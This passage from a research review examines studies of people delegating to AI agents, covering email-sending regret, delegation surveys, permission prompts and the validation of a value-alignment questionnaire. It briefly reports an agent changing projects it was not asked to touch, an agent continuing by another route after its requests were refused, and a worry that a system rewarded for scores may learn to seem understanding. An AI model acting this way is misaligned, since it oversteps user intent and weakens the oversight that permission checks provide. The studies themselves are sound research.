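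The seriousness ratings are also a poor measure of how much extra work a failure caused. One participant threw away all of an agent's changes, redid the fix by hand and began reviewing every later change before saving it, yet rated the failure as only slightly serious. Asking how long the repair took would have been more useful.

### Regretting an action rather than a result

The Reddit categories include failures where the user objected even though the result was fine. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call one form of this *delegation regret*. The user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted beyond what they would have authorised.

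Twenty computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, using invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions, including whether they would have wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
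| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students named the lack of a preview or confirmation as the riskiest aspect of the email, though most thought the text was adequate or good. Choosing the file to submit had higher stakes, but few wanted the agent to ask first. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, not simply when the stakes are high. But they classed both tasks as irreversible in their study design. A simpler explanation is that the agent sent the email itself, whereas the student still had to submit the file.

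It is less clear that the agent exceeded its authority. The task was to draft *and send* an email, and one student wrote that a safeguard should exist "even though I prompted OpenClaw to send the email". By the definition used here, sending it was not overreach. The request was underspecified because it did not specify whether the student would read the email first, and the agent missed this unstated part of their intent.

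The evidence for regret is also indirect. The researchers did not ask students whether they regretted anything, but inferred it from free-text answers. Many of these answered a question about the most confusing or risky aspect of a task, which prompts people to name a risk. The email also had the lowest success rating, so disappointment with the result may have contributed. Task order may also have had an effect, since it was the same for every student.

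The schedule task is a cleaner example because nobody had asked for a new file. In eight of the 20 responses, students were surprised that the agent had saved one to the folder without telling them. Researchers could test the idea properly by having the agent send identical emails with and without a preview, then asking students whether they would take the email back if they could. If more students regretted the email when they had no preview, the quality of the text could not be the reason.

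### How much people want to hand over

Opinion surveys measure attitudes to delegation before anything has gone wrong. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 289 adults in the United States each considered nine everyday tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do it all. They chose "the entire amount" in 15.0% of answers and "none" in 16.0%. People wanted the most automation for travel and communication and the least for mental health, where 31.8% of answers were "none".

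Communication also had the largest share of answers in favour of full automation, at 25.3%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the students' reaction to the email, since a person can want an agent to do all the work of writing and sending a message and still want to see it before it goes.

The researchers conclude from written comments that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person approves the important steps. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Yet only 8.8% of the usable comments explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say. That figure could easily be too low, because the question was about how the AI should do the task and didn't mention approval. The survey of agent failures showed how much people leave out when nobody prompts them. Asking "Should it check with you before the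 last step?" for each task would give a much better estimate.

All the tasks were hypothetical, and most participants already knew a good deal about AI. Their answers show what they expect to want, which may change after an agent makes a mistake on a real task, such as booking the wrong flight.

### What practitioners say about permission

People who program with agents have to decide many times a day whether to let the agent act. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default; respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

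These answers depend on the wording. Elsewhere in the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. In the full sample, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents were doing, but 62.6% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. Salerno and colleagues had no records of behaviour to compare with the answers. But most of Anthropic's testers failed to reject a planted dangerous command, so either careful reading is rarer than people say or it doesn't help much.

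People were clearer about their limits. More than half said they would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%), access to email or other personal information (58.9%), or administrator rights (56.1%). Only 23.4% said they would never allow deletion, though 69.2% said they were less likely to allow it. Denying the agent access to email would have protected Yue's inbox but also prevented the help she wanted.

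The interviews show why permissions are a poor record of intent. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The agent had permission to make those changes, so a check of permissions alone would not reveal the problem. Another practitioner refused several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking and continued in a different way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A refusal can rule out one command or a whole approach, and the usual permission prompt doesn't distinguish between the two.

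Approval is just as ambiguous. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, and another often approves them in a rush to finish. Some researchers have proposed systems that learn from past approvals when to stop asking, but Salerno and colleagues warn that such systems could treat tiredness as a preference. Their warning is a practical example of Gabriel's objection to revealed preferences.

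### How researchers validate a questionnaire

Pochampally and colleagues wrote their own questions, as did the researchers behind the envisioning questionnaire for image generation. Validating a questionnaire means collecting evidence that its scores are consistent and that they measure what their name suggests. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, did this for perceived value alignment, which they define as how far a person sees an agent's values, goals and preferences as matching their own. They proceeded as follows:

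1. They collected 1,429 statements from existing questionnaires on related subjects, such as teamwork and shared understanding. After rewording them to suit any system and removing duplicates and irrelevant ones, they had 274.
2. Seven experts rated how relevant each statement was to the definition, which left 106.
3. Several hundred people each watched or read about one AI system, such as a household robot or a travel assistant, and rated all 106 statements. The researchers kept 518 sets of answers after removing careless ones.
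4. They used *exploratory factor analysis*, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. Each group is called a factor and may reflect a single underlying opinion. This left 15 statements in two factors.
5. They tested the two factors on 259 new people with *confirmatory factor analysis*, which checks whether a structure chosen in advance fits new answers. They dropped two more statements, leaving 13.

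Eight of the statements measure *value understanding*, for example that the system "can put itself in my shoes". The other five measure *value manifestation*, for example that it "led me away from what I wanted". People rate each statement from 1 to 5. The researchers reverse the scores of the five unfavourable statements, average each factor separately and then average the two results.

The next check is reliability, usually measured by Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form, for *k* statements whose ratings have an average correlation of *r*,

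α = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Eight statements with an average correlation of 0.50 give an alpha of 4 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.89. Five statements with the same correlation give only 2.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.83, so a longer questionnaire has a higher alpha even if its statements are no better. The actual alphas were 0.890 for understanding and 0.905 for manifestation, both well above the usual minimum of 0.70. A high alpha means only that the answers are consistent, as they would be for five rewordings of one irrelevant question.

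Hegemann and colleagues tested whether manifestation and understanding scores differ between systems that should score differently. They showed some people a travel assistant that planned a budget trip to London, England, and others one that confused it with London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. Manifestation scores differed by 0.96 standard deviations and understanding scores by 0.45. For a careful and a risky self-driving car, the differences were 0.81 and 0.24. The scores were largely unrelated to how much people like technology in general, as intended. They were more closely related to trust, with a correlation of 0.67 between manifestation and how reliable and competent people found the system.

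### Where the scale is still uncertain

The researchers chose the number of factors partly by judgement. Two standard rules gave six and eight, but they settled on two because a plot showed that further factors added much less. They also dropped the last two statements after looking at the confirmatory sample, so the good fit they report for the 13-statement version comes from the same answers that helped shape it. A new sample would test the fit more fairly.

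A more serious problem is that all eight understanding statements are favourable and all five manifestation statements are unfavourable. People differ in how readily they agree with any statement, so favourable and unfavourable statements can form separate groups even when they concern the same thing. The two factors may partly reflect this. They must differ somewhat, since the wrong London lowered one score about twice as much as the other, but measuring how distinct they are would require a version of the questionnaire with both kinds of statement in each factor.

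The wording problem also affects the one statement about influencing what the system does. The researchers first placed it in the manifestation group, then removed it because it matched the other statements poorly. This could mean that users judge control and fit separately, which would be consistent with the distinction between them. But it was also the only favourable statement in that group, so the wording alone might explain the mismatch.

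### What a questionnaire about intent would need

The five manifestation statements are a good starting point for measuring intent. One is about whether the outcome "mismatched what I had aimed for", and two closely resemble statements in the envisioning questionnaire. But the people who tested them judged a system they had watched or read about. They had no trip to plan, so they could not discover that they had wanted something else.

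Building a questionnaire about intent would mean repeating the same steps with people doing their own tasks. The statements should come partly from interviews with them, because existing questionnaires may not cover side effects or preferences that form along the way. Some statements about fit should be worded favourably and others unfavourably, and the same goes for those about sense of control. The statements should also measure the same factors across iterative steering, specification and delegation. If "it did what I wanted" means "the page is right" to someone steering a chatbot and "it sent nothing without asking" to someone delegating to an agent, their scores aren't comparable.

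The test with the two Londons would have to change too. Participants could write down their requirements privately, and the researchers could then give some of them a result that breaks one requirement. On a useful questionnaire, that result would score lower, and lower still if the requirement mattered a lot. A second test could keep the result the same and add a few friendly sentences about how well the system understands the user. If the fit score rises, the questionnaire is measuring how friendly the system sounds. Hegemann and colleagues raise a similar worry about using their scale in training, since a system rewarded for high scores may learn to appear understanding.

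Even a well-validated questionnaire records only what the user noticed. If the manager's page asked for €421,000 instead of €412,000 and she missed the change, she would honestly report a perfect fit. Researchers could plant such errors, collect ratings, then point out the errors and ask for new ratings. The drop in ratings would show how much misfit users had not noticed.
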